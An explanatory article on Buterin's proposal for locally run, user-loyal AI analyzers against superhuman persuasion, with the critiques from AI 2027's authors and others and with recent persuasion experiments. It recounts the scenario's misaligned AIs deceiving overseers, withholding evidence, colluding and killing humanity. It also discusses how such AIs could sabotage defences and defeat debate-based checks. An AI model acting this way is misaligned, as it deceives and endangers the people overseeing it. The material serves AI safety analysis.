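# Vitalik Buterin's proposal for locally run defensive AI against hostile persuasion

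## What Buterin proposed, and the scenario he was answering

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposed in July 2025 that people could resist a highly persuasive AI if each had an AI that ran on their own device, worked only for them, and checked incoming information for lies and manipulation. Buterin has written on technology and society for years, and Fortune (2023) noted that his influence had spread well beyond cryptocurrency. The proposal takes up a few paragraphs of *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an essay mostly about pandemics and computer security.

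The essay responds to AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the scenario, told month by month at first, AI far beyond human ability arrives by the end of 2027. There are two endings, and Buterin disputes the one in which everybody dies.

### How humanity loses in AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain's best system, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this and ask the company to stop using it. A committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it.

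Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 is so useful that cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress come to rely on it, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. In 2028 it reaches a secret understanding with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. A year later the two governments agree to replace both systems with a single successor, Consensus-1, which the AIs have proposed and designed. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of both predecessors, although its official goal is for both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. It has no rival left. In mid-2030, when it already controls governments and the media, it decides that people are in the way of its factories. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly in major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the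 survivors.

Persuasion matters in AI 2027, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors keep it ordinary. They are not sure that even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything it chose, so they do not depict that. Agent-5 lobbies, trades favours, gives very good advice and plays down arguments that would count against it. The plot would still make sense, they write, if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. One reason, according to their short summary, is that the humans wanted to deploy the AI widely anyway because they were racing China.

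### Buterin's complaint

Buterin objected to the scenario's final steps, not to its dates as most critics did. In those steps, the leading AI acquires godlike powers while "everyone else's (economic and defensive) capabilities stay in roughly the same place". He thinks this contradicts the scenario's own forecasts, in which people can cure cancer and ageing and upload minds by 2029, because a civilization able to do that should also be able to clean its indoor air.

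Buterin estimates how well defenses could work against the bioweapon. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they stay home, might cut it by a factor of 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these give a factor of 18, within the range of 10 to 20 that he suggests. That would be enough, he says, to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, including measles. These are rough guesses, and he accepts that a biological war against an AI would still be extremely dangerous. But the defenders don't need to win outright, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a good reason not to attack if there is a high probability that the attack would at least partly fail.

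All this requires somebody other than Consensus-1 to have strong AI. Buterin acknowledges this, arguing that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit sensors, lamps and filters in buildings. In AI 2027, however, the second-strongest AI has by then merged with the strongest, so Buterin is changing one of the story's assumptions as well as drawing out its consequences. The change is plausible. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain has two strong competitors only one month behind it. Some readers were unconvinced, including a commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong forum repost of the essay, who expected a superintelligence to find a better way of killing people than any plan humans could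 think of.

### Why persuasion could undo the other defences

Filters and vaccines help only if people bother to install and take them. Buterin therefore names three conditions for his physical defences to work:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every city's and country's defences and switch them off at once.
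- Consensus-1 does not control what people read and hear to the point that nobody wants to do the work of defence.

Buterin regards local control of security as a political choice that societies can still get right. He admits that he is more optimistic about hacking than most experts. He argues that a superintelligent bug finder would do great damage if only attackers had it, but that developers with such tools can find the flaws before they release the code.

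The remaining threat is that an AI might persuade a critical mass of people that they need no defence against it, and that anyone who tries to build one is a criminal. Buterin calls this ability super-persuasion, a power to change people's minds far beyond that of any human. It threatens the whole scheme because people who have been persuaded not to defend themselves will not use even excellent defences.

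One of Buterin's two remedies is a less monolithic information ecosystem. He is glad that online discussion is spreading across more separate places as Twitter's dominance fades, though the process is chaotic. He does not say why this helps, but presumably many separate audiences are harder to win over than one large one.

The other remedy is the defensive AI. Individuals need "locally-running AI that is explicitly loyal to them", he writes, to offset online threats and dark patterns (designs that steer users against their own interests). He mentions early pilots such as Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans on the user's phone, and sees protection against scams as a natural market for trying out the idea. He wants anyone facing a "Wildly Superintelligent" persuader to have the help of "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer acting on your behalf".

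The analyzer is the core of the proposal, but Buterin says little about how it would work. Its name suggests that it examines what reaches the user and gives advice, while the user still decides. It only has to show its user what is wrong with somebody else's case, not win anyone over to a cause of its own. The word "slightly" leaves open the important question of how far the analyzer can lag behind the persuader and still be useful. People who follow AI often measure such a capability gap in months of progress, but Buterin gives no figure.

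### Why the analyzer should be local

A local model is an AI model that runs on hardware the user controls, such as a laptop or phone, instead of on a company's servers. In the July essay, Buterin doesn't argue separately for running the model locally, but his reasons are easy to find there and in his earlier writing.

One reason to run the defensive AI locally comes from the plot of AI 2027. Agent-5 persuades people as their trusted assistant, on computers that it comes to control. An official who doubted Agent-5 would need a second opinion from a system that it does not run. Buterin also warns that a powerful AI could subvert top-down defences and turn them into weapons. Spreading the defence across millions of separately owned devices avoids the single target that one company's server presents, at least if the devices do not all get their updates from the same place.

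Privacy is another reason to run the analyzer locally. An analyzer has to read its user's messages and know a good deal about the user to be of much use, and a company that held this information would have what a manipulator needs. Buterin had complained in 2023 that modern technology runs through central choke points, whose operators can gather information, manipulate outcomes or shut people out.

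When a person runs a model at home, nobody else can quietly alter or withdraw it. This doesn't ensure that the model acts in the user's interests, since whoever trained it shaped its behaviour. People can also run only the models that somebody has made available. Some come built into devices, and the rest are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, even if the training data and code stay secret. Buterin's views on open-weight AI follow partly from this dependence on others to make models available.

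### A smaller goal, and some caveats

Buterin doubts that everyone could have such a tool in time, calling this "a very difficult goal". His fallback is to equip the people who make collective decisions directly: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others at certain companies. He thinks this may be enough if collective decisions matter most and everything important happens within one election cycle, as AI 2027 implies. In his experience, many of these people already consult several AIs.

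*AI 2027* partly supports Buterin's proposal. Two changed votes on a committee of ten would have stopped Agent-4, and the scenario dates humanity's last plausible chance of control to December 2027, months before the public gets access to Agent-5. But the six members in the majority were afraid of losing to China, and OpenBrain's own researchers had already warned them that the evidence against Agent-4 was serious. A defensive AI loyal to its user could have repeated that warning, but it would have been more useful a few weeks later, when Agent-5 began to choose which evidence the committee saw.

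Buterin expects superhuman AI later than 2027 and says his case gets stronger the longer it takes to arrive. He agrees that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world, but replies that AI 2027 does not assume today's world. He calls his arguments speculative and asks that nobody act as if they, or the details of AI 2027, were near-certain.

### The place of the idea in d/acc

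The proposal grew out of a programme Buterin had set out two years earlier. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in praise of technology and markets. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) agreed that technology had done enormous good, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. It means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, and preferring those that do not concentrate power. He thinks these two aims support each other. For example, Switzerland can leave a great deal of power to its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade.

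Buterin sorted defence into four kinds. The two physical kinds are large-scale defence, such as infrastructure that keeps working in a war, and defence at the scale of biology, such as vaccines and clean air. He separated the two digital kinds by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where everyone agrees, such as a thief breaking into somebody's digital wallet. With a misleading post or a dubious investment, people may not agree, and he called the tools that help them info defence.

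His 2023 examples of info defence mostly relied on collective judgement. One was Community Notes, Twitter's system for attaching corrections to posts, which favours notes approved by users across the political spectrum over notes that are merely popular. Another was prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices reflect how likely bettors think each event is. He also wanted cryptocurrency wallets to warn users about scams. He wrote that info defence is "inherently more collective than cyber-defense" because a person has to draw on a large and sophisticated group to work out what might be true.

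Buterin's January 2025 update, *d/acc* (2025), tied these defences to AI takeover. He wrote that an AI could take over by hacking computers, by creating a plague, or by convincing people either to trust it or to distrust each other, and he proposed info defence against the last of these. The essay opens with a scene from 2042 in which a locally run, open-source assistant recommends restaurants with safe air to a person with an immune condition. Six months after the essay, Buterin proposed using this kind of local assistant to resist persuasion.

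The personal analyzer covers cases that the collective tools can't. Community Notes can correct a public post that many people see, but not a private conversation in which a persuader writes a different message for each person, because the crowd has no common text to judge. An analyzer on the user's device can read that conversation as it happens. However, it relies on one model's judgement instead of agreement among people who usually disagree, so the model's mistakes and biases matter more.

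The proposal is also in some tension with Buterin's earlier views. In his 2023 essay he doubted that a balance of power among many superintelligent AIs would last, and wrote that people using tools by hand could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than they do. He hoped then that humans and machines would merge, beginning with brain-computer interfaces. He explained his worry about balance in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast. If all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same, so a system twice as powerful as its rival is still twice as powerful years later. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes a larger one, and a sudden breakthrough could let the leader take everything. An analyzer could stay only slightly weaker than the persuader in the first case, but would soon fall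 further behind in the others. Buterin does not refute this in the July essay. He argues that people can influence the leader's advantage, and much of his policy advice is about keeping it small.

Buterin has kept to the broader aim since. The podcast *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) uses the phrase "sanctuary technology" for systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

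### What he concluded for policy

Buterin wrote that slowing down superintelligent AI is still good, because ten years of preparation are safer than three, and thirty are safer still. He prefers to do this through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, with no exemption for military projects, which he considers the main source of risk. In the January update, he had sketched one mechanism, in which industrial AI chips would keep running only if several major international bodies signed off every week. This was meant to make it possible to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He also continued to support transparency rules for AI companies and most work on alignment (making AIs behave well).

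Buterin disagreed with many AI safety advocates about who should have strong AI. Some oppose open-weight models because they think defence is hopeless, so the only safe course is for a well-meaning developer to reach superintelligence first. Buterin replied that defence is hopeless precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, and that opposing open weights is therefore riskier than it looks. But he would not speed up frontier AI merely because the result was open. His position on this is fairly close to that of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander calls himself neutral and estimates that the best open models trail the closed ones by about six months.

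Buterin applied the same reasoning to the race with China. If a single dominant AI is dangerous in itself, then helping a leading American lab win faster removes the countermeasures people would need if that AI turned out to be misaligned. He still held this view in November 2026, when he argued in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) against Alexander's hope that the more careful companies would race ahead and use their lead for safety.

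Buterin's last recommendation is to "armor the sheep", or make the likely victims harder to hurt. Discussions of dangerous technology often assume that safety requires one dominant power watching everybody for threats, an approach he compares to hunting down all the wolves. A loyal analyzer can protect its user from a manipulative message without anyone knowing who sent it, whereas a surveillance system has to find the attacker and could be used against everyone if a hostile AI captured it.

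## The argument step by step, and the objections to each step

Buterin describes the analyzer in a few sentences and never lists what would have to be true for it to protect anyone. His argument seems to need four premises. The list is a reconstruction, and neither the wording nor the order is his:

1. An analyzer exists that is nearly as capable as the persuader.
2. It is loyal to its user.
3. It reaches the people who make the important decisions before they make them.
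4. A person with an analyzer judges better than the same person alone.

If any of these is false, the proposal fails. Critics have attacked all four, mostly in July 2025. The day after Buterin published his essay, Kokotajlo copied it to LessWrong and responded to it passage by passage. Several other AI safety researchers joined the discussion in the comments on that post, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and some sided with Buterin.

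### How far behind the analyzer would be

Kokotajlo rejected Buterin's claim that the scenario's rapid progress is inconsistent with its weak defenders. In his picture of 2028, which the published scenario leaves out, the leading companies and their AIs absorb, partner with or crush their competitors. Wonderful technologies still arrive, but nearly all of them come from the AIs of OpenBrain and DeepCent. By the time people need an analyzer, no independent company can supply a good one.

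He also doubted that a surviving rival would be close enough to the leading AI. He accepted that a friendly superintelligence backed by a company could counter any particular attack in time. But he thought a six-month lag was probably too long, because the stronger AI might think of a plan the defenders had missed or find a way to sabotage their work. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI.

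Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might take off, thought it was fine for defenders to start six months late. Taking over the world and defending it both require a great deal of physical infrastructure, which takes years to roll out, so the defenders still have time.

Part of the disagreement may be about speed. If capability doubles every T months, a lag of L months leaves the leader ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). Buterin cites a trend in which the length of the tasks that AI can finish alone doubles about every seven months. At that pace, a six-month lag means a factor of 1.8 and a three-month lag a factor of 1.3. If doubling took only one month, the same lags would mean factors of 64 and 8. Task length is a poor measure of persuasive skill, and nobody knows how large the factor could be before an analyzer stopped working. But the significance of a lag in months depends on how fast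 AI is improving, and T would shrink in an intelligence explosion. Buterin worried about this faster-than-exponential case in his interview with 80,000 Hours.

Davidson's reply also applies better to air filters than to persuasion. A persuader needs no factories and can send a new message to millions of people in a day. Slow construction helps in a different way, by leaving people time to recover. If the robots and weapons that would make their mistake permanent took years to build, people whom an AI had misled in January could still change their minds in June.

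### Whether anyone could make it loyal

LessWrong readers gave their highest rating to Kokotajlo's comment, which objected to the word "loyal". In the ending that Buterin disputes, nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain thinks it has. Perhaps some academics or a small company work out in 2028 how to align an AI of roughly human ability, but by then such an AI is too weak to matter, and OpenBrain's systems may hold its developers back with regulation and distractions.

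Making an AI loyal also takes time. Kokotajlo expected a company that took the trouble to align its AI to fall more than three months behind, a longer lag than he could be hopeful about. So the analyzer that people had most reason to trust would probably be one of the weaker ones. This makes the proposal harder to carry out than it looks when one considers capability and loyalty separately.

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote AI 2027, suggested that being able to check an AI's alignment matters more than being able to build an aligned AI oneself. People who could check would at least be able to reject a disloyal analyzer. Lifland thought a superintelligence could probably stop people from learning how to check, but that AIs only somewhat above human level might find this difficult.

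The researcher Abram Demski raised a related problem. In AI 2027, all the best AIs belong to one coalition, so any advanced defence would have to come from them. If a defence threatened their plans, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version. Demski added that more companies might not solve this, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. An analyzer from one company could therefore share the faults of a persuader from another.

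Davidson doubted that an AI could hold back like this without being detected. Suppose OpenBrain's staff ask their AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, and human experts list their own 50. If the experts find a great idea that the AI missed, the staff have some evidence that it is misaligned, and they can train it to stop withholding ideas. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't do all this and that the benefit was unclear. The test also catches only the omissions that human experts notice.

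Kokotajlo responded by comparing OpenBrain's AI to OpenAI. Many people don't want OpenAI to gain huge, unaccountable power, and outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would prevent it. He thought OpenAI might well be doing none of them, yet there is no outcry, because people disagree about which reforms matter and the company can point to others. Similarly, OpenBrain's AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Some employees would conclude that it was evil, but they couldn't convince enough of their colleagues.

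Lukas Finnveden, another AI safety researcher, thought the comparison understated the employees' power. He argued that a few charities could not change what OpenAI does, but most of civil society and the US government together probably could, and that OpenBrain's staff have that greater kind of power over their own AI. Kokotajlo called this fair, and said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI and only a few suspicious junior employees. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether the people in charge already have doubts. An analyzer is supposed to help raise such doubts, but people who have none are unlikely to insist that the analyzer come from somebody else.

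### Whether hostile AIs would stick together

A user might get honest warnings even from an AI with bad goals, if it had something to gain by exposing its rivals. Finnveden thought this unlikely, because if there were several superintelligences and all of them were misaligned, they would have good reason to overthrow humanity together and share the gains, and would be able to coordinate.

Davidson asked why the AIs would side with each other instead of with some group of humans. A single defector could inform on all the rest. Humans can offer that defector a reward through laws and courts they intend to keep, while AIs plotting a takeover have to rely on promises from partners who are lying and breaking the law. Davidson compared the plotting AIs to revolutionaries who turn on one another after they win. The reward doesn't need to be huge if the AI cares much more about its first resources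 than about later ones. Another commenter suggested that an AI might prefer a deal with humanity that gave it 80 per cent of the universe's resources to a deal with two other AIs that gave it a third.

Finnveden agreed that collusion wasn't certain, but he thought the AIs would probably find ways to communicate. They could also arrange to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so that none of them had to rely on promises. And even if a generous offer would prevent the takeover, he put the chance that humans would make one below half. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to strike useful deals, and that humans might not. Thane Ruthenis also objected that humanity could not enforce such a deal, and that any tool the AI supplied for checking it would contain a hidden flaw.

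Davidson's argument is useful to Buterin mainly before AIs become much smarter than people, because a would-be defector can then still show humans something they can verify. The argument also implies that analyzers from several sources are worth having even if nobody fully trusts any of them, provided they don't all share the same reason to lie.

### Who would build it, and when

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, had not yet read Buterin's essay when he commented. He repeated a question he had put more generally to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead of destructive AI: where was the AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis (delusions that conversations with a chatbot set off or feed), and why had nobody built it beforehand? He added that even after Covid-19, governments neither closed the laboratories that make viruses more dangerous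 nor invested massively in early defences.

His question is a good one because the example needs no superintelligence. Experiments on whether chatbots can correct false beliefs may show that such a tool could work, but he was asking why people didn't already have it. A likely reason is that people with delusions don't look for a cure. Buterin's proposed starting market, protection from scams, avoids this problem because most people know they don't want to lose their savings. But people don't seek protection from a persuader that leaves them feeling well informed. The scam market could still put analyzers on many devices before people needed them for anything else.

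Kokotajlo wrote that he agreed with Buterin's argument up to the fallback of equipping only the decision-makers. In AI 2027, he argued, those decision-makers have nowhere to get an analyzer only slightly weaker than OpenBrain's AI. DeepCent might have one, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would not and should not trust a Chinese system. He added that perhaps nobody will have the skill to build the analyzer until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI may already be working against anyone who tries.

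Even if the analyzer were built, people would have to be willing to use it. Kokotajlo pointed out that in the scenario, the American government decides in late 2027 that OpenBrain's AIs are aligned, and later sees only evidence that seems to confirm this. Seeking a second opinion would slow the government down in a race with China. One commenter imagined a hostile AI making disaster preparation look low-status and distracting everyone with culture wars. But Finnveden thought the government might well buy military AI from several companies. If officials also bought advice from several companies, they would have a second opinion without first having to suspect anyone. They would have to start early, though, while they still had several independent suppliers.

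### Whether the advice would help

Even if an official has a capable, loyal analyzer in time, its advice may not improve the official's judgement. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised this problem in response to Buterin's 2023 essay. An AI can learn to manipulate from a clear signal, because it can try something, see whether the target does what it wants, and adjust. Defence has no equally clear signal, because it is hard to tell manipulation from a good argument that changes somebody's mind. An analyzer that blocked every persuasive message would protect its user from lies but would also prevent the user from learning anything important.

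Dai's argument is weakest for questions that facts can settle. A bank can find out whether a payment went to a thief, and developers can train a scam detector on the answer. The argument is much stronger for questions such as how much power to give an AI, where no later event clearly shows which answer was correct. Dai also worried more broadly that AI would speed up science more than philosophy, because scientific answers are easier to check during training.

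Buterin has said that defence as a whole can succeed even if one area favours attack. That is reasonable for most areas, but persuasion is an exception because a defeat there can make the other defences useless.

Finnveden doubted that people could use the advice even if it were honest. He thought that once AIs passed some level of ability, humans would probably be unable to judge between AIs that accused each other of misalignment, or to tell which technical plan would leave humans in charge. Davidson asked whether he meant that debate would stop working, referring to a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue opposite sides and a human decides who is right. A persuader and an analyzer competing for the same person's judgement are much like the two AIs in a debate.

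Finnveden did mean that, and he gave two known difficulties. Sometimes an AI knows the deciding information but humans have no way to check it. An argument can also be so long and tangled that the honest side knows it contains an error but cannot locate it. The second difficulty is serious for the analyzer. Finding a single flaw is usually easier than building a whole case, which is one reason to think a weaker AI could keep a stronger one honest. A persuader that could hide the flaw would take away that advantage.

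Davidson replied that people can understand some evidence without following an AI's reasoning, such as an attempt by the AI to copy itself out of the company's computers, or experiments showing that it knew a correct answer and withheld it. He conceded that a misaligned AI might expect this and choose only plans too complicated for another AI to expose, but pointed out that this would leave it with fewer plans. Even an analyzer that can't win every argument might therefore make a takeover harder. It would be most useful for finding discrepancies that users can verify themselves, rather than as a rival authority they have to trust.

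### What Kokotajlo conceded, and what he asked for

Kokotajlo agreed with much of the essay. He accepted that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if Buterin is right about defence, that building one dominant AI is not the only way forward, and that longer timelines leave more room for defensive technology. He also suspected that real events would be messier than his scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept short and simple. He thought there might be a war instead of one clean strike with bioweapons.

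Even so, he did not expect humanity to win. He wrote that Buterin's defences might prevent a sudden total victory, but that a country also has to survive what follows. It would not be enough for France's power grid to withstand superintelligent hacking if France then had to fight an army of robots and drones from both the United States and China.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario. One page would describe defensive technologies people could start on now, a second would show where events diverge from AI 2027, and up to three more would continue the story to about 2035. The story would have to explain how the misaligned AIs fail to take over after winning the trust of political and corporate leaders, or why they never win it. Kokotajlo predicted that the attempt would expose the proposal's problems, particularly the question of who builds the analyzers and when,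 but said he hoped he was wrong. He later asked Davidson for a similar story.

The challenge is fair, because the four premises have to hold at the same time. A writer could easily invent a strong rival company for one objection and a suspicious government for another. It is much harder to show both arising early enough, alongside an aligned AI that hasn't fallen behind. Even a convincing story would show only that the plan is coherent, not that it is likely to work, and the same is true of AI 2027.

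### Buterin against "Plan C"

The opposite approach is to make the most powerful AI trustworthy, so that nobody needs protection from it. Kokotajlo leaned this way in 2025. He preferred to protect likely victims where possible, but noted that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everybody body armour. He thought that with superintelligence, the most powerful AIs at any moment have to be aligned, even if some weaker ones are not. He wanted to achieve this through international coordination rather than through a single winner.

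A sharper version of the dispute began in late 2026, after Scott Alexander published "Against SURA" (short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander used the name for the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop building dangerous AI whatever their rivals do, and that employees should quit. Alexander's first choice, Plan A, is a global pause. But he expects it to fail, so he wants to keep open a Plan C, in which the more careful companies reach superintelligence first. He objects that SURA would ruin Plan C by removing those companies from the race.

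Buterin replied on 28 November and said he had only medium confidence in his view. As he describes Plan C, the careful companies widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become truly dangerous, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one AI safe. They release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin found this more thoughtful than the openly nationalist case for winning the race, but thought the two were the same in practice. In both, a group decides that it is good and should therefore get the most dangerous technology first.

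Most of his objection is moral. He thinks people should act in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same, a principle he says he learned partly from Alexander's essays. Alexander once called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, while violence and rhetoric work equally well for either side. Buterin thinks Plan C abandons this ideal. Alexander's distinction also suggests an answer to Dai, although Buterin doesn't use it that way. If an analyzer can turn a contest of rhetoric into one of evidence, the side with the truth gains an advantage that may offset some of its weakness.

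Buterin also has practical objections to Plan C, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The plan assumes that a powerful system can be aligned and that the leader can keep control under the pressure of a race. If several laboratories follow it, each may see the others' speed as a threat. In addition to d/acc's widely distributed defences, he suggested physically dividing a model's parameters among several countries, which would make it harder for one organization to control the whole model.

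Alexander's answer appears in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). His first choice is still a pause that everyone accepts, and his second is a pause among the careful companies, though he admits that they might fail to agree on one. But he sees no reason for the better side to surrender when bargaining fails, and compares SURA to asking Ukraine to stop fighting. Pace instead imagines Mexico's government learning that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a citizens' militia plans to overthrow it first and restore democracy afterwards. Pace doubts that the government should reward the militia.

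The choice is less stark than either comparison suggests. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company should stop training on its own, move its staff to alignment and products in the meantime, and resume training if nobody follows. Mowshowitz also disagrees with Alexander about SURA, but accepts that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that.

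The main problem with Plan C for the analyzer is that the plan works by making the gap between the best AI and all others as wide as possible, which leaves outsiders with much weaker tools for checking what the best AI tells them. This may do little harm if the best AI's makers have aligned it, but if they mistakenly believe they have, as OpenBrain does, nobody else is in a good position to find out.

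Buterin wants public model weights partly to narrow that gap, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). But open weights also help attackers, who can persuade people with the same model that others install as an analyzer. In the 2025 discussion, Yonathan Arbel pointed out that people already remove the safeguards from many open models, and that a future breakthrough might run on a small cloud.

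## Experiments on AI persuasion and on AI help against it

Researchers can't yet test an analyzer against a superintelligence, but they can test a milder version of the contest, with current chatbots as persuaders and as advisers. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2026.

### How persuasive AI is now

In text conversations, AI already changes people's minds more than expert humans do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. The median chat lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

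Compared with the control group, the AI models moved opinion by about 14 points. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online workers by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them raised their effect only to 9.7 points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

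The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its persuasive effect, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People who read more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

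This points to two useful jobs for an analyzer, neither of which requires it to out-argue the persuader. It could check facts, which people evidently do badly during a conversation. It could also slow the conversation down and pick out the few claims that matter. Fact-checking has a limit, though, because a persuader can mislead with carefully selected true claims.

Most of the effect fades if the persuasion is not kept up. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In an earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

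### Open and hidden persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

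The analyzer seems best suited to exposing hidden steering, because it can point out a motive that the user has missed, but here the hidden steering had almost no effect. In the open conversation the motive was already plain, so an analyzer could have helped only by judging whether the arguments were good, which is the harder task that Dai worried about.

However, the two chatbots differed in intensity as well as secrecy. The covert one had to wait for its subject to come up, while the open one discussed it for the whole conversation. Covert persuasion could have a much larger effect when the user has come for advice on the very decision that the AI is meant to influence.

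Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the real world. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Reaching voters who would rather talk about something else is a different problem from the one in AI 2027, where officials seek out Agent-5's advice.

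### Warnings and disclosures

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as taking large risks with their money. After the third reply, about half saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could click a tag to see the phrase, the tactic and its possible motive. These users' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the chatbot's goal than the beliefs of people who saw no disclosures.

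The interface displayed tactics that the chatbot had planned before writing each reply, though, so it didn't have to detect them. An analyzer facing a real persuader would have only the text. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more often than expected by chance. This is evidence for Dai's claim that manipulation gives off no clear signal. The researchers had also instructed the chatbot to back off when a user resisted, which a determined persuader would not do.

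It is also unclear how much effect the tags had beyond that of the opening notice. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a notice without tags. Before talking to a persuasive chatbot, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt such systems to persuade or manipulate, and that the systems may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the paragraph cut the change in political opinion by 48 per cent. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would argue made no significant difference.

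So an analyzer has to do better than a free warning that isn't tailored to the conversation. One way is to be selective, because a general warning may lead people to discount good arguments along with bad ones. Orchinik and Rand did not test their warning on a chatbot that was correcting a mistake, but they did find that people's general trust in AI did not fall.

Warning people about the motive behind a message seems to be more useful than telling them AI wrote it. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them*, describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which the labels had no effect on persuasion, even though most participants believed the labels. Teaching people how the systems work may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), AI agents were less successful at persuading people who had first played the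 part of a language model in training.

Smith and colleagues and Orchinik and Rand all measured beliefs straight after the conversation, so their results don't show how long the protection lasts.

### A weaker AI as adviser

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing Buterin's proposal. Its "warden" is an AI that reads a user's conversation with another AI but can't see that AI's private reasoning. After each turn, the warden either sends the user a private note or stays silent. It can't block anything, and the user makes the decision.

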